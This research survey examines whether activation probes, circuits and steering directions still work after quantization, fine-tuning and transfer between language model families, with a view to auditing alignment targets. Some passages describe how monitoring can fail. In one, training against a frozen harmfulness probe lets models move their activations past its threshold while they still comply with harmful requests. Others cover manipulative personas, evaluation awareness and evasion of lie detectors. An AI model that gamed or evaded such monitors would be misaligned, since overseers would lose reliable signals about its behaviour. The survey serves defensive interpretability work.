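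A recipe can also work on a new model but measure a different property. The Assistant Axis is defined relative to a model's default persona. If post-training accidentally gave the next model a manipulative default persona, the same four steps would still produce an axis, and the model would score as fully in character while manipulating its users. A target that requires the model to stay near the assistant end therefore needs a separate check that the default persona is good.

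## What fine-tuning and other routine updates do to probes and circuits

A target has to keep working after updates to its original model before it can carry over to another company's. Developers regularly compress a model to make it cheaper to run, or fine-tune it for a new use. The updated model starts from the old one's weights, so its layers and attention heads stay in the same positions and its activations keep roughly the same axes. An auditor can therefore apply the old probe or circuit unchanged and see whether it still works.

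### Frozen probes after an update

Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, ran this test on two small chat models, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B. Duan trained linear probes to detect four properties of a prompt:

- whether the request is harmful;
- whether the text contains personal information;
- whether the situation is high-stakes, in prompts built from artificial templates;
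- whether an alarming request is really unsafe or only sounds unsafe, which Duan calls "refusal-compliance".

Duan then froze the probes and applied them to versions of the models updated in twelve ways. Five were forms of quantization, which stores a model's numbers with less precision. The other seven used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that leaves each weight matrix *W* unchanged and learns a small correction *BA*, so that the layer uses *W + BA*. Because *B* and *A* are thin matrices, Duan's version trains only about 115,000 numbers for a matrix with 3,584 rows and columns, instead of 12.8 million. Merged LoRA adds the correction to the weights permanently, and QLoRA trains it on top of a quantized model.

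With six layers per model and five probes for each layer, this gave 2,520 combinations, or cells:

| Update | Cells | Median change in AUROC | AUROC fell by 0.05 or more | AUROC ended below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit or 4-bit quantization | 480 | −0.002 | 1.5% | 0% |
| Weight-only quantization | 240 | −0.006 | 3.3% | 0% |
| Quantization of weights and activations | 120 | −0.006 | 0.8% | 0% |
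| LoRA | 720 | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| Merged LoRA | 720 | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.8% |
| QLoRA | 240 | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

Quantization rarely harmed the probes, but fine-tuning often did. The harm also varied with the property being probed. Across all the updates, AUROC fell by at least 0.05 in 57% of cells for personal information, 36% for harmfulness, 21% for high stakes and 8% for refusal-compliance. Some of the fine-tuning taught the models to remove personal information from text, which may partly explain why the personal-information probes did so badly. The labels for the refusal-compliance probes describe the request, not whether the model refuses it, so the stability of these probes does not establish that the models' refusal mechanism stayed the same.

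The 2,520 cells are also not fully independent, because the five probes for each layer share most of their training data and merging the LoRA correction made almost no difference to which cells failed. All the fine-tuning results come from four corrections per model. Both models are small by current standards, and LoRA is light fine-tuning, so the exact percentages may not apply elsewhere. The contrast between quantization and fine-tuning is more secure, because Duan found it in both models and for every cutoff between 0.03 and 0.07.

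### A moved direction or a lost signal?

A frozen probe can fail after fine-tuning even though the model still represents the property just as clearly. Suppose a probe reads activations along the horizontal axis, where harmful requests average 1 and harmless ones average −1, each with a standard deviation of 1. Its AUROC is 0.92. If fine-tuning rotates the line between the two groups by 60°, the averages along the old axis shrink to 0.5 and −0.5, and the AUROC drops to 0.76. A new probe trained along the rotated line would score 0.92 again. If fine-tuning had instead made the two groups overlap completely, no new probe could tell them apart.

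Duan's results suggest that updates move the information a probe reads, through a rotation or something similar, rather than erase it. In 42 cells, Duan trained new probes on the updated models, and the median probe recovered 98% of the lost AUROC. Duan also tried a repair that needs no labels. This method runs the same prompts through the old and new models, fits a linear map from the new activations to the old ones, and gives the mapped activations to the original probe. In a separate grid of 216 cells, 105 needed no repair, and this method repaired the other 111.

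A repair only had to recover half the lost AUROC, which is a lenient standard, but typical results were much better. Realigned privacy probes scored 0.853 to 0.861, compared with 0.855 before the update. Performance got worse when Duan fitted the map to mismatched pairs of activations, so the success depended on a real correspondence between the two models.

However, all four properties are visible in the prompt's text, and almost any working language model will retain a lot of information about its prompt. The repairs show that the information is still available in a simple form, but they don't show that the model still uses it in the same way.

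#### Larger updates that did less damage

*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) studied much heavier training and found almost no loss in probe performance. Tsatsos trained probes to detect unsafe requests on four base models from the Qwen and Llama families, then applied them to the developers' chat versions and to reasoning models that DeepSeek had distilled from the same base models by fine-tuning them on 800,000 examples produced with a stronger model. On the main test set, AUROC changed by −0.011 to +0.027, although the direction from safe to unsafe requests had rotated by 17° to 35°.

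In the simplified example, a 35° rotation would lower AUROC from 0.92 to 0.88. On the distilled models, the real probes kept 88% to 98% of the available separation between the two groups, more than the 82% to 86% that the rotation alone would have left. Part of the rotation was probably in directions that don't affect the probes' scores. The angle between the old and new directions is therefore a poor way to decide whether a probe still works.

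The two papers conflict less than they seem to. Tsatsos used the same prompts as Duan's refusal-compliance probes, which were the most stable probes in Duan's experiment. He also picked layers where the distinction was clear, while Duan tested the same six layers in both models whether or not they were good choices. An auditor can't infer from Tsatsos's result that a probe for personal information would survive too, just as Du and colleagues' stable probes for simple facts did not guarantee that probes for sycophancy would be stable.

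The timing of the update may also matter. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) compares directions for whether a model recognises an evaluation, taken at several stages of training in two OLMo models. The base model's direction had a cosine similarity of 0.72 with the later ones in the smaller model and 0.83 in the larger one. After the first stage of post-training, the directions were nearly identical, with cosines of at least 0.998. But many of Duan's probes failed after a little more fine-tuning, even though they came from models that had already been through post-training, so a finished chat model is not always a stable starting point.

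### A good ranking with the wrong threshold

AUROC measures only ranking, but a monitor in use also needs a threshold for raising an alarm. Suppose a developer sets the threshold so that 1% of harmless prompts exceed it. If the scores are normally distributed and an update raises them all by 1.3 standard deviations, about 15% of harmless prompts will set off the alarm, but the AUROC won't change because the ranking is the same.

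Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, tested frozen probes and thresholds in 18 comparisons using public updates to language models. AUROC never changed by more than 0.006, and every probe would have passed Duan's criteria. Yet the false-alarm rate at least doubled in ten comparisons and fell by at least half in another. In the worst case, it rose from 1.0% to 15.1%.

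Resetting the threshold on stored harmless prompts solved this without any new labels. Duan's realignment was less reliable. It left the false-alarm rate off by more than a factor of 1.5 in all 27 cases with one kind of fitted map, and in 13 of the 27 with another. A developer who realigns a probe and checks only its AUROC could therefore think the probe was fixed when its threshold was still badly set.

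A target such as "the harm signal stays below 5" may therefore need a new threshold after an update, not only when it is applied to a different model family.

### What happens to circuits

Early work on circuits suggested that fine-tuning mostly strengthens what is already there. Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, studied how Llama-7B remembers which of seven boxes holds an object. They traced this ability to 72 attention heads. They then kept exactly the same heads in three fine-tuned versions of the model and replaced the output of every other head with its average:

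| Model | Fine-tuned on | Accuracy of the whole model | Accuracy with only the 72 heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | – | 66% | 66% |
| Vicuna-7B | Conversations | 67% | 65% |
| Goat-7B | Arithmetic, with LoRA | 82% | 73% |
| FLoat-7B | Arithmetic, all weights | 82% | 72% |

Random sets of heads scored about zero. The original circuit therefore survived all three kinds of fine-tuning, and its groups of heads kept their roles in passing along the position of the right box. The heads did better in the arithmetic models than in Llama, but they account for less than half of the improvement, 7 of the 16 percentage points in Goat. When Prakash and colleagues searched the arithmetic models from scratch, they found circuits of about 175 heads that included nearly all of the original 72. A target requiring the original heads to track the boxes would have carried over, but one forbidding any other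 head from contributing would have failed.

Llama could already do this task fairly well. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*, instead chose tasks that a model initially fails. For example, LoRA raised Pythia-1.4B's accuracy at adding and subtracting numbers up to 300 from 18% to about 80%. They found the circuit at several points during fine-tuning and counted how many of its nodes and edges had changed. Relative to the size of the original circuit, edges changed two to three times as much as nodes. Most of the added and deleted edges were in the middle layers, and the early layers changed little. Edges also changed more than nodes with full fine-tuning and in two larger models.

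The two results are compatible, because fine-tuning may reuse a circuit that already works but rewire one that doesn't. If so, a target tied to a well-established ability is safer than one tied to an ability the model is still learning.

However, edges will tend to change more than nodes even if nothing unusual is happening, because a node usually stays in a circuit as long as any of its edges do. Some of the changes may also come from the circuit search, which can pick different edges each time it runs, as Bayat Makou and colleagues found in the same Pythia model. *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry* (2026) sets a stricter standard, requiring a before-and-after difference to exceed the variation between repeated runs of the same post-training.

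A similar check weakens one of the more striking claims about fine-tuning methods. In *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-3B on science questions. Supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates example answers, preserved 52% of the heads in the original circuit, while reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, preserved 68%. But these circuits contain about half of all the heads in the model. A random set of heads as large as the supervised model's circuit would include 46% of the original ones, so 52% is barely better than chance. The chance figure for reinforcement learning is 51%, which makes its 68% more meaningful, though the experiment covers only one model and one task.

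#### The same heads, used differently

Fine-tuning can also leave a mechanism in place but change how strongly the model relies on it. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (Gupta, Zhang and Jin, 2026) studies models that abandon a correct answer when the prompt hints at a wrong one, for instance when the user says "I think the answer is B." In versions of Llama, Qwen and Gemma, resetting eight attention heads to the values they have without the hint reversed 69% to 92% of these switches.

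Post-training did not create these heads. Base models also followed hints in plain text, and copying the base model's weights for the heads into the chat model barely changed its behaviour. Fine-tuning a base Llama on about 200 ordinary assistant examples, none containing hints, was enough to make it follow hints in chat format.

The last stage of post-training, reinforcement learning, then made hints more influential in 12 of 13 tests. To find out why, Gupta and colleagues swapped attention patterns in six middle layers between the models from before and after this stage. For hints like the one above, this moved each model 61% to 73% of the way to the other's behaviour. An auditor who only confirmed that the same heads were present would have missed this change.

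### Training on the target itself

In all these cases, the probe or circuit changed as a side effect of training for something else. If a developer instead uses the internal signal as a training objective, training rewards any change that improves the signal, even one that doesn't affect the model's behaviour.

*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) tests this with two models that readily comply with harmful requests, a Mistral model and a version of Llama 3 8B whose refusal mechanism the experimenters had removed. At each step, the model writes responses and a probe gives every token a score *z*, which is positive if the token looks harmful. Training then minimises

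max(0, 1 + *z*)

averaged over the tokens, plus a penalty for changing the model's answers to ordinary requests. The experiment compares three ways of handling the probe. The experimenters froze it, kept adjusting it to the model's current activations, or replaced it after each step with a new one trained from scratch.

When the probe was frozen, the loss fell to zero, but the models kept complying, and their harmfulness score, on a scale from 0 to 1, stayed above 0.40. The activations for harmful and harmless responses had shifted in the same direction, far enough to put even the harmful ones on the safe side of the probe's boundary. Suppose the probe's score starts at 2 for harmful responses and −2 for harmless ones. Subtracting 3 from both gives −1 and −5, so the loss is zero for both, but the gap is still 4 and the model can write exactly what it wrote before.

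Adjusting the probe removes this shortcut, because the boundary moves with the activations. During training, the adjusted probes rotated by up to about 90°, and the models became much less harmful. Replacing the probe at every step worked about as well. The method also raised Qwen3-14B's score on a test of honesty under pressure from 0.47 to 0.63 with one probe per layer, and to 0.75 with several.

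The models became less harmful, but not quite in the way a developer would want. They explicitly refused at most 1% of harmful requests, and often produced garbled text or reinterpreted the request instead. In one case, a model answered a question about bombs with a recipe for a "bomb dish". The probe penalised harmful-looking activations but gave no guidance on what a good answer would be. The honesty-trained model's answers remained coherent.

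Adjusting the probe may not work in other settings. *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (2025) cites earlier experiments in which training against a lie detector produced either honesty or evasion, depending on the details. The adjusted probes also relied on a fixed set of labelled responses, so they could only be as good as those labels.

### Why a target needs more than a monitor

A monitor only has to detect something, so if an update makes it unreliable, the developer can fix it by retraining the probe and resetting the threshold, even if the new direction has little in common with the old one. A mechanism-based target usually depends on a further claim, for instance that the harm signal determines whether the model helps, and retraining the probe doesn't test that claim.

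In the training experiment, the experimenters fitted new probes to the Llama models after training. An auditor who saw only the scores of these probes could not tell which model was safer, because the AUROC for harmfulness was 0.90 in both. The model trained against a frozen probe still complied with harmful requests, while the model trained against an adjusted probe mostly did not.

A model's behaviour can also change without a matching change in the probe signal, even when nobody trains on that signal. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) follows an OLMo model through 2,400 steps of reinforcement learning on code. The model's accuracy at recalling the right item from a prompt fell from 59% to 51%, but probes refitted during training showed no clear trend. The information seems to have remained available while the model got worse at using it. *Represented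 but misread* (2026), which covers six open base models and their post-trained versions, likewise attributes changes in behaviour to how models read out what they represent.

After each update, an auditor has to repeat the causal intervention as well as the probe. If the developer has used a probe's output as a training signal, the auditor should not rely on that probe, since a good score may only mean that the model's activations have moved past the probe's decision boundary.

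## Carrying a probe or a steering direction from one model to another

A probe often keeps working after its model is lightly fine-tuned. Separately trained models, however, have different axes and often different widths, so a probe trained on one may not have the right number of entries for another. If two models represent the same things in different coordinates, it should be possible to convert one model's directions into the other's. A developer could then apply a mechanism-based target to a new model without collecting new labelled examples. This would be especially useful for properties such as deception, where good examples are scarce.

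### Two rules for converting a direction

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, convert directions from a model A to a model B in four steps:

1. They run both models on the same neutral text, with no labels for the concept, and record the activations *h*ᴬ and *h*ᴮ at the end of each passage. They used 12,800 passages from Wikipedia.
2. They fit a matrix *M* and an offset *b* that predict B's activations from A's: *h*ᴮ ≈ *Mh*ᴬ + *b*.
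3. They fit a second map in the reverse direction: *h*ᴬ ≈ *Nh*ᴮ + *c*.
4. They convert a steering direction *δ* to *Mδ*, and a probe *w* to *N*ᵀ*w*.

The rules differ because a steering direction is a change in an activation, while a probe is a formula for a score. If A's activation moves from *h* to *h + δ*, the prediction for B moves from *Mh + b* to *Mh + Mδ + b*. The offset cancels, and the change is *Mδ*. For the probe, we want B's activations to give the same score that A's would have given. Substituting the reverse map gives

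*w · h*ᴬ ≈ *w* · (*Nh*ᴮ + *c*) = (*N*ᵀ*w*) · *h*ᴮ + *w · c*

The constant *w · c* does not affect AUROC, but an auditor who wants to keep the old alarm threshold has to account for it.

Suppose B stores the same two numbers as A, but the first is ten times as large, so that (*x*, *y*) in A becomes (10*x*, *y*) in B. A push of (1, 1) in A corresponds to a push of (10, 1) in B. But a probe that computes *x + y* in A needs the weights (0.1, 1) to compute the same sum in B. Converting the probe with the steering rule would give it the weights (10, 1) and a score of 100*x + y*, which depends almost entirely on *x*. The two rules agree if B's activations are a rotated copy of A's, because a rotation's transpose is its inverse.

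### Detecting a concept and changing it

Even within a single model, a direction that works well as a probe can work poorly for steering. Suppose the average activations for true and false statements differ by 2 along each of two axes. Within each group, activations have a standard deviation of 4 along the first axis and 1 along the second, with no correlation. If the activations are normally distributed, the difference between the averages, which points along (1, 1), has an AUROC of 0.75 as a probe. The best probe points along (1, 16), mostly along the less noisy axis, and has an AUROC of 0.93. But pushing a false statement's activation along (1, 16) barely moves it along the first axis, so it never resembles the activation of a typical true statement.

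To study this trade-off in real models, Sadeghi and Becker tested a range of directions

*w*(λ) ∝ (Σ + λ*I*)⁻¹Δ

where Δ is the difference between the two groups' averages, Σ is the covariance within the groups and *I* is the identity matrix. A small λ gives a direction that avoids noisy axes, and a very large one gives Δ itself. They tested these directions for truthfulness and sentiment in versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B. To compare steering fairly, they scaled each push so that it changed the model's predictions on unrelated text by the same amount.

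In all six combinations of model and concept, the best steering directions were closer to Δ than the best probe was. The best probes had AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for Δ. But directions near the best truthfulness probes changed the models' preference for true answers only 21% to 64% as much as Δ did. For sentiment, the best probes steered about as well as Δ. Directions in between often did better than either, but this advantage shrank or disappeared when the probe and the steering test used the same texts. In Gemma, Δ detected truthfulness poorly, with an AUROC of 0.60, but steered the model effectively.

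A developer who checks a target by steering along its probe direction could therefore wrongly conclude that the concept hardly affects the model's answers. Ying and colleagues' general truth direction, which detected lies but worked poorly for steering, may be an example.

### Transfer between three model families

Sadeghi and Becker tested two concepts on each of the six ordered pairs of three models, for twelve cases in total. In every case, the transferred probe kept 81% to 91% of the above-chance performance of the target model's own probe. For example, if the target's own probe has an AUROC of 0.95, which is 0.45 above chance, a transferred probe that keeps 85% of that margin has an AUROC of about 0.88.

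With the transferred probe, the chance of scoring a random harmless example above a random harmful one rises from 5% to 12%. If the scores for harmful and harmless examples are normally distributed with equal spread, a monitor that raises false alarms on 1% of harmless examples would catch about half the harmful ones with the model's own probe, but only about a quarter with the transferred one.

Steering transferred less well than the probe in 11 of the 12 cases. The transferred Δ had 44% to 93% of the effect of the target's own Δ. Before the experiment, Sadeghi and Becker defined a concept as strongly shared in a role if the transferred direction kept at least 80%, and weakly shared if it kept less than 50%. By these criteria, nine cases were inconclusive, mostly because steering fell between the two cutoffs. In two of the other three, the concept was strongly shared in both roles, and in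 the third, only as a probe.

The gap between probing and steering is tentative for several reasons. AUROC cannot exceed 1, which makes good probes look more alike than they are. When Sadeghi and Becker measured how many standard deviations separated the two groups, the transferred probes kept only 65% to 79% of the original separation, and did better than steering in nine of the twelve cases. Eight of the twelve cases involve Gemma, so an oddity in that model would affect all eight. The maps explained 48% to 70% of the variance in activations on neutral text but only 13% to 47% on the texts about truthfulness and sentiment, so some of the steering loss may come from a poor map.

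The choice of rule matters a great deal. For truthfulness, the transferred directions kept these shares of the performance of the target's own:

| From → to | Probe, by the probe rule | Probe, by the steering rule | Steering, by the steering rule | Steering, by the probe rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama → Qwen | 81% | 62% | 64% | 61% |
| Llama → Gemma | 89% | 10% | 44% | 30% |
| Qwen → Llama | 83% | 74% | 54% | 39% |
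| Qwen → Gemma | 88% | 10% | 53% | 21% |
| Gemma → Llama | 91% | 83% | 62% | −13% |
| Gemma → Qwen | 89% | 87% | 69% | −3% |

An auditor who used the steering rule to convert a truthfulness probe from Llama to Gemma would find almost no signal, and might conclude that Gemma doesn't represent truth in a comparable way. The proper rule for probes recovers most of the signal from the same activations.

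### From small models to large ones

Transfer should be easier within a family, where models share a tokenizer (the rules for splitting text into tokens) and much of their training data. Bello, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis*, propose that an affine map (a matrix plus an offset) connects the activations of such models. They tested this by steering Gemma-2-9B with vectors from Gemma-2-2B. A transferred vector that suppresses refusal worked about as well as one computed in the larger model, though they used only 15 responses at each steering strength. On most of the multiple-choice tests they ran, transferred vectors also shifted the larger model's answers much as its own vectors did.

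The paper's formula for converting a vector adds the map's offset, even though the offset should cancel. Every converted vector therefore contains the same extra component, whatever behaviour it is meant to control. It is unclear how much this affected the results.

*Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025), which also uses the two conversion rules, transferred vectors between the same two sizes of Gemma to change the language of a response. Transfer worked well for some languages and poorly for others. So even if an auditor finds that a map works for a few concepts, it may fail for others.

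A map between models can work even if it is fitted without activations. Lee, Weber and colleagues (2025), in *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings*, fitted a linear map using only the output vectors, which a model compares with its last activation to score each possible next token. They used it to transfer steering vectors to Llama-3-8B from the 1B and 3B versions, for behaviours such as sycophancy, refusal and corrigibility. Most had effects similar to those of the larger model's own vectors.

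Lee and colleagues' explanation is that adding a token's output vector to the last activation makes that token more likely, and that adding it to the residual stream at an earlier layer has some of the same effect. Their vector for short-sighted choices, such as taking a million dollars today over a billion a year from now, was close to the output vectors for "simpler" and "immediate". At a later layer, the reversed vector was close to the output vector for "wait". Some successful transfers may therefore show only that two models associate a behaviour with similar words, not that they share a mechanism for it.

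### Agreement up to a rotation

Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, studied how changes inside a model affect its output. For each word, they calculated the direction at a given layer that most increases the model's tendency to produce that word, averaged over many passages. They then used 6,000 words to fit a rotation that aligns these directions in two models, and tested it on 300 other words. A rotation is a restrictive map because it can't stretch some axes and shrink others.

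Steering a model toward "dog" also raises the probability of "puppy" more than that of "carburetor". Murphy and Brostow measured these side effects on 2,499 other words, and compared the effects of a rotated direction with those of the receiving model's own direction. Across 56 pairings of language models from different families, the average correlation was 0.78 in the middle layers. The best unrestricted linear map reached 0.85, so the rotation achieved about 92% of the best linear map's correlation. When they shuffled the words before fitting the rotation, the correlation fell to zero or below.

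Part of this agreement again comes from the output vocabulary, because a linear map between output vectors alone reached 0.68. But about a quarter of the way through the models, that map reached less than 0.5, while maps based on the word directions reached about 0.85. The models therefore seem to share part of the process that turns earlier activations into words, as well as the words themselves.

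A rotated direction from a text-only model also worked in Qwen3-VL-2B, a model that answers questions about images. Murphy and Brostow showed Qwen two dogs side by side and added a rotated "elephant minus dog" direction from a Llama model to one half of the image. Qwen then reported an elephant in that half. In tests with several pairs of objects and four source models, this succeeded 92% of the time, and it never worked with a shuffled rotation.

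Qwen3-VL learned from images and text together, so Murphy and Brostow also tested 19 image classifiers that had never processed text. Directions from language models raised the score of the intended class in every pairing, but only 23% as much as the classifier's own directions did. About two thirds of the increase also went to closely related classes. The rotation captured 84% of what the best linear map achieved, but that map achieved little, so two models can agree "up to a rotation" and still have fairly little in common.

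These results also don't mean that activations in general differ only by a rotation. If the difference were exactly a rotation, Sadeghi and Becker's two rules would have given the same results. The main tests used directions for single words, which limits what they show about alignment targets, because a direction that makes a model more likely to say "honest" may not make its answers honest.

### Successful steering despite a low cosine

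After converting a direction, an auditor might compare it with one computed in the new model. Xing, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?*, found that a low cosine similarity between the two doesn't mean the transfer has failed. They computed directions for six emotions in three models that take both images and text, separately from photographs of faces and from short stories. They then fitted rotations between the models using activations for 3,000 ordinary photographs without emotion labels.

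They tested each direction by adding it while Qwen3-VL-8B looked at a face, and measured the change in the log-probability of the matching emotion word. Qwen3-VL's own directions from photographs raised it by 4.96. Directions from the other two models had these effects:

| Source of the direction | Map | Cosine with Qwen3-VL's own | Change in log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3, photographs | None | 0.00 | +0.04 |
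| Ministral-3, photographs | Rotation | 0.47 | +3.33 |
| Ministral-3, stories | None | 0.00 | +0.16 |
| Ministral-3, stories | Rotation | 0.29 | +3.01 |
| InternVL3.5, photographs | None | 0.71 | +4.83 |
| InternVL3.5, photographs | Rotation | 0.56 | +3.89 |
| InternVL3.5, stories | None | 0.93 | +4.45 |
| InternVL3.5, stories | Rotation | 0.35 | +3.21 |

For Ministral-3, the rotation turned useless directions into effective ones, even though the story directions had a cosine of only 0.29 with Qwen3-VL's, which is still far above the roughly 0.02 typical of unrelated directions. The two sentiment transfers into Gemma are more striking, because Sadeghi and Becker found that the transferred directions had 72% and 70% of the effect of Gemma's own, despite having cosines of −0.17 and −0.02 with them.

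For InternVL3.5, the rotation made the transfer worse. Its language component comes from a Qwen model, so the two models already have similar axes and an imperfect map only adds error. A rotation fitted instead to photographs of neutral faces raised the cosine for photograph directions from 0.71 to 0.83, but steering still became slightly weaker. An auditor should therefore try the old direction unchanged first if the models share an ancestor, and should judge any map by its effects, not the cosine.

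An average change in log-probability can also hide failures. Even with Qwen3-VL's own directions, steering toward disgust made the model answer "disgust" for fewer than 1% of faces, compared with 14% to 60% for the other emotions.

### When the map creates the correspondence

A map with enough freedom can make unrelated directions match. Activations in these models have thousands of entries, so a linear map can send any six independent directions exactly to any other six. A rotation has less freedom because it preserves the angles between directions, but it can still match unrelated directions closely. When Xing and colleagues fitted a rotation to all six pairs of emotion directions, the matched directions had cosines of at least 0.98. When they replaced one model's emotion directions with random ones, the cosine was still 0.87. They got a more meaningful result by fitting the rotation to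 five emotions and testing it on the sixth. The average cosine was then 0.13 to 0.45 for real emotions, depending on the source of the directions, and about zero for random directions.

Another risk is that a nonlinear map can itself compute the feature being probed. Suppose model A has a direction for whether exactly one of two statements is true (XOR again), while model B only represents whether each statement is true. If the map from B to A contains a small neural network, that network can compute the XOR, and A's probe will appear to work on B.

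Sudakov, Bar-Shalom and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps*, trained more flexible maps for 42 ordered pairs of models from three families. To predict each layer of one model, they pass a weighted mix of the other model's layers through a small neural network. Each prediction usually drew on several neighbouring layers, and restricting it to one made the match worse. A transfer between two single layers, such as those that Sadeghi and Becker used, may therefore fail only because part of the signal is in another layer. Sudakov and colleagues used their maps to transfer a hallucination probe and a steering intervention, with better results than earlier methods. But they point out that the most expressive maps tend to be the hardest to interpret.

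Several controls help to distinguish a real correspondence from one that the map created:

- **Held-out concepts.** The researcher fits the map on neutral text or other concepts, so that it can't simply learn to match the directions under test. If the concept's labels influence the fit, transferring a probe may amount to training a new one.
- **Shuffled pairs.** The researcher matches each input or word in one model with the wrong one in the other, and fits the map again. If the transfer still works, it doesn't depend on the models representing the same things in corresponding ways.
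- **Random directions.** The researcher adds a random direction with the same side effects on unrelated text. When Sadeghi and Becker steered Llama toward "I don't know", abstentions rose by 44 percentage points on questions it had answered wrongly and inconsistently. A random direction raised them by 7 points, so some of the effect came from disturbing the model at all.

These controls don't solve the XOR problem, because a network that computes XOR on neutral text can also compute it for a new concept. The simplest safeguard is to keep the map linear. The transferred probe is then a linear probe on the new model, and can succeed only if the information is linearly available there.

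### Corresponding information, different use

Even a perfect map between two models doesn't show that they use a signal in the same way. Two copies of a model could be identical up to layer 20, but the later layers might use the truth signal to choose an answer in the first copy and produce whatever the user wants to hear, regardless of that signal, in the second. At layer 20, the map between the copies is the identity, and a truth probe transfers with no loss. Yet only the first copy would meet a target that requires the truth signal to govern the answers.

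Transferred steering is a better test, because the same push would change the answers of only the first copy. But it only shows that a model responds when someone adds the signal. The model may not rely on the signal in normal operation, which an auditor can test by removing it. When Xing and colleagues removed the part of Qwen3-VL's image activations that lay along the model's emotion directions, its accuracy at recognising emotions fell from 98.6% to 78.1%. Removing a random part of the same size had almost no effect. The experiment used the model's own directions, so it doesn't establish that removing transferred ones would have the same effect.

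A transferred probe may also reflect the old model's representations rather than the new model's, because it estimates the score the old probe would have given the same text. If the old model represented a common misconception as true and the new one represents it as false, the transferred truth probe could still score it as true. Sadeghi and Becker's results for "unknown" are mildly reassuring. The three models agreed only moderately on which questions they couldn't answer, yet transferred probes kept 89% to 96% of the above-chance performance of the target model's own probes. But on most of those questions, the model openly declined to answer, which is probably easier to detect than a misconception. Before relying on a transferred truth probe, an auditor should test it on statements where the two models are known to disagree.

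## What can be proved about models that behave alike

Experiments can only compare models that already exist, so a developer could rely more on a portable target if there were a proof that any model with the right behaviour must also have the right internal structure. The philosopher W. V. O. Quine gave a general reason to doubt this when he argued that different theories can make the same predictions while describing the world in radically different terms. Méloux and colleagues give an example from physics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics posit different underlying entities but predict the same experimental results.

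Two models that make the same predictions can still have different axes, because rotating a model's representations can leave its outputs unchanged. Matching predictions might still guarantee that the models contain the same information, or that a simple map can convert each model's representations into the other's.

### Natural latents

*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) studies when one agent can be sure that its concepts translate into another's. In its setup, two agents, Alice and Bob, each build a probabilistic model of the same environment. Each model contains latent variables, which explain the observations but are not directly observed. Alice and Bob assign the same probabilities to two observables, *X*₁ and *X*₂, but may explain them with different latents.

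Suppose the environment is a sealed container of gas that has settled at an even temperature. *X*₁ and *X*₂ are the positions and velocities of all the molecules in two well-separated regions. The temperature Λ then meets two conditions, at least approximately:

- Mediation: once we know the temperature, the details of one region tell us nothing more about the other. In symbols, P(*X*₁, *X*₂ | Λ) = P(*X*₁ | Λ) · P(*X*₂ | Λ).
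- Redundancy: either region alone is enough to work out the temperature, so Λ = *f*₁(*X*₁) = *f*₂(*X*₂) for some functions *f*₁ and *f*₂.

Wentworth and Lorell call a latent that meets both conditions a natural latent. Their central theorem is that any latent that mediates between the observables determines any latent that is redundant across them. To see why, suppose Bob's latent mediates between the two regions but leaves the gas equally likely to be at 20°C or 30°C. Given Bob's latent, the regions are independent, so half the time one region would indicate 20°C and the other 30°C. This never happens in a gas at an even temperature. Bob's latent must therefore determine the temperature, even if Bob has no word for it.

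If Alice's latent is natural, it is therefore a function of whatever latent Bob uses, as long as Bob's latent fully explains the connection between the two regions. Only natural latents have this guarantee. Bob could use *X*₁ as his latent, because once we know the exact state of the first region, we can't learn anything more about it from the second. He could also use *X*₂. Alice's latent can be a function of each only if she can work it out from either region alone, which is the redundancy condition.

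The theorem also holds approximately. Suppose someone flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes which side came up more often, and then does the same with another 1,000 flips. The two batches will give the same majority unless the coin is nearly fair. If every bias is equally likely beforehand, seeing one batch leaves an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits about the majority in the other, compared with 1 bit for a fair coin toss. The theorem's error is at most the mediation error, which is zero here, plus twice the redundancy error. So someone who knows the bias has, on average, at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the majority.

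Many pairs of observables have no useful natural latent. An exact one exists only if some quantity can be read from either observable and explains everything that connects them. A weaker version of the conditions allows the latent to remain uncertain after we see both observables, as long as the second adds nothing to what we learned from the first. A commenter on *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* gives the example of a room's temperature, which affects whether the mirror fogs up and whether you have goose pimples. You can't tell the exact temperature from either, but if both change at about the same point, you can tell from either one whether the room is above or below it. Wentworth and Lorell conjectured that a coarser latent of this kind always exists, to within a comparable approximation. They found an invalid step in their 2025 proof and announced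 a new proof in August 2026. A concept that is too fuzzy to translate exactly may therefore have a coarser version that does translate.

Bob's conditions are fairly realistic for a language model. Everything a Mamba model carries forward from the first half of a text mediates between the two halves under the model's own predictions, because nothing else from the first half can affect what it predicts next. If the model predicts well enough, what it carries forward must determine anything that both halves reveal.

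However, the function that recovers Alice's latent from Bob's may be complicated. The theorem guarantees that Bob's latent contains the information, but not that the information lies along a direction. If Bob stores the velocity of every molecule, recovering the temperature requires averaging the squared speeds. A linear probe on the velocities would find almost nothing about the temperature, because molecules are equally likely to move in either direction along any line.

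### Are honesty and corrigibility natural latents?

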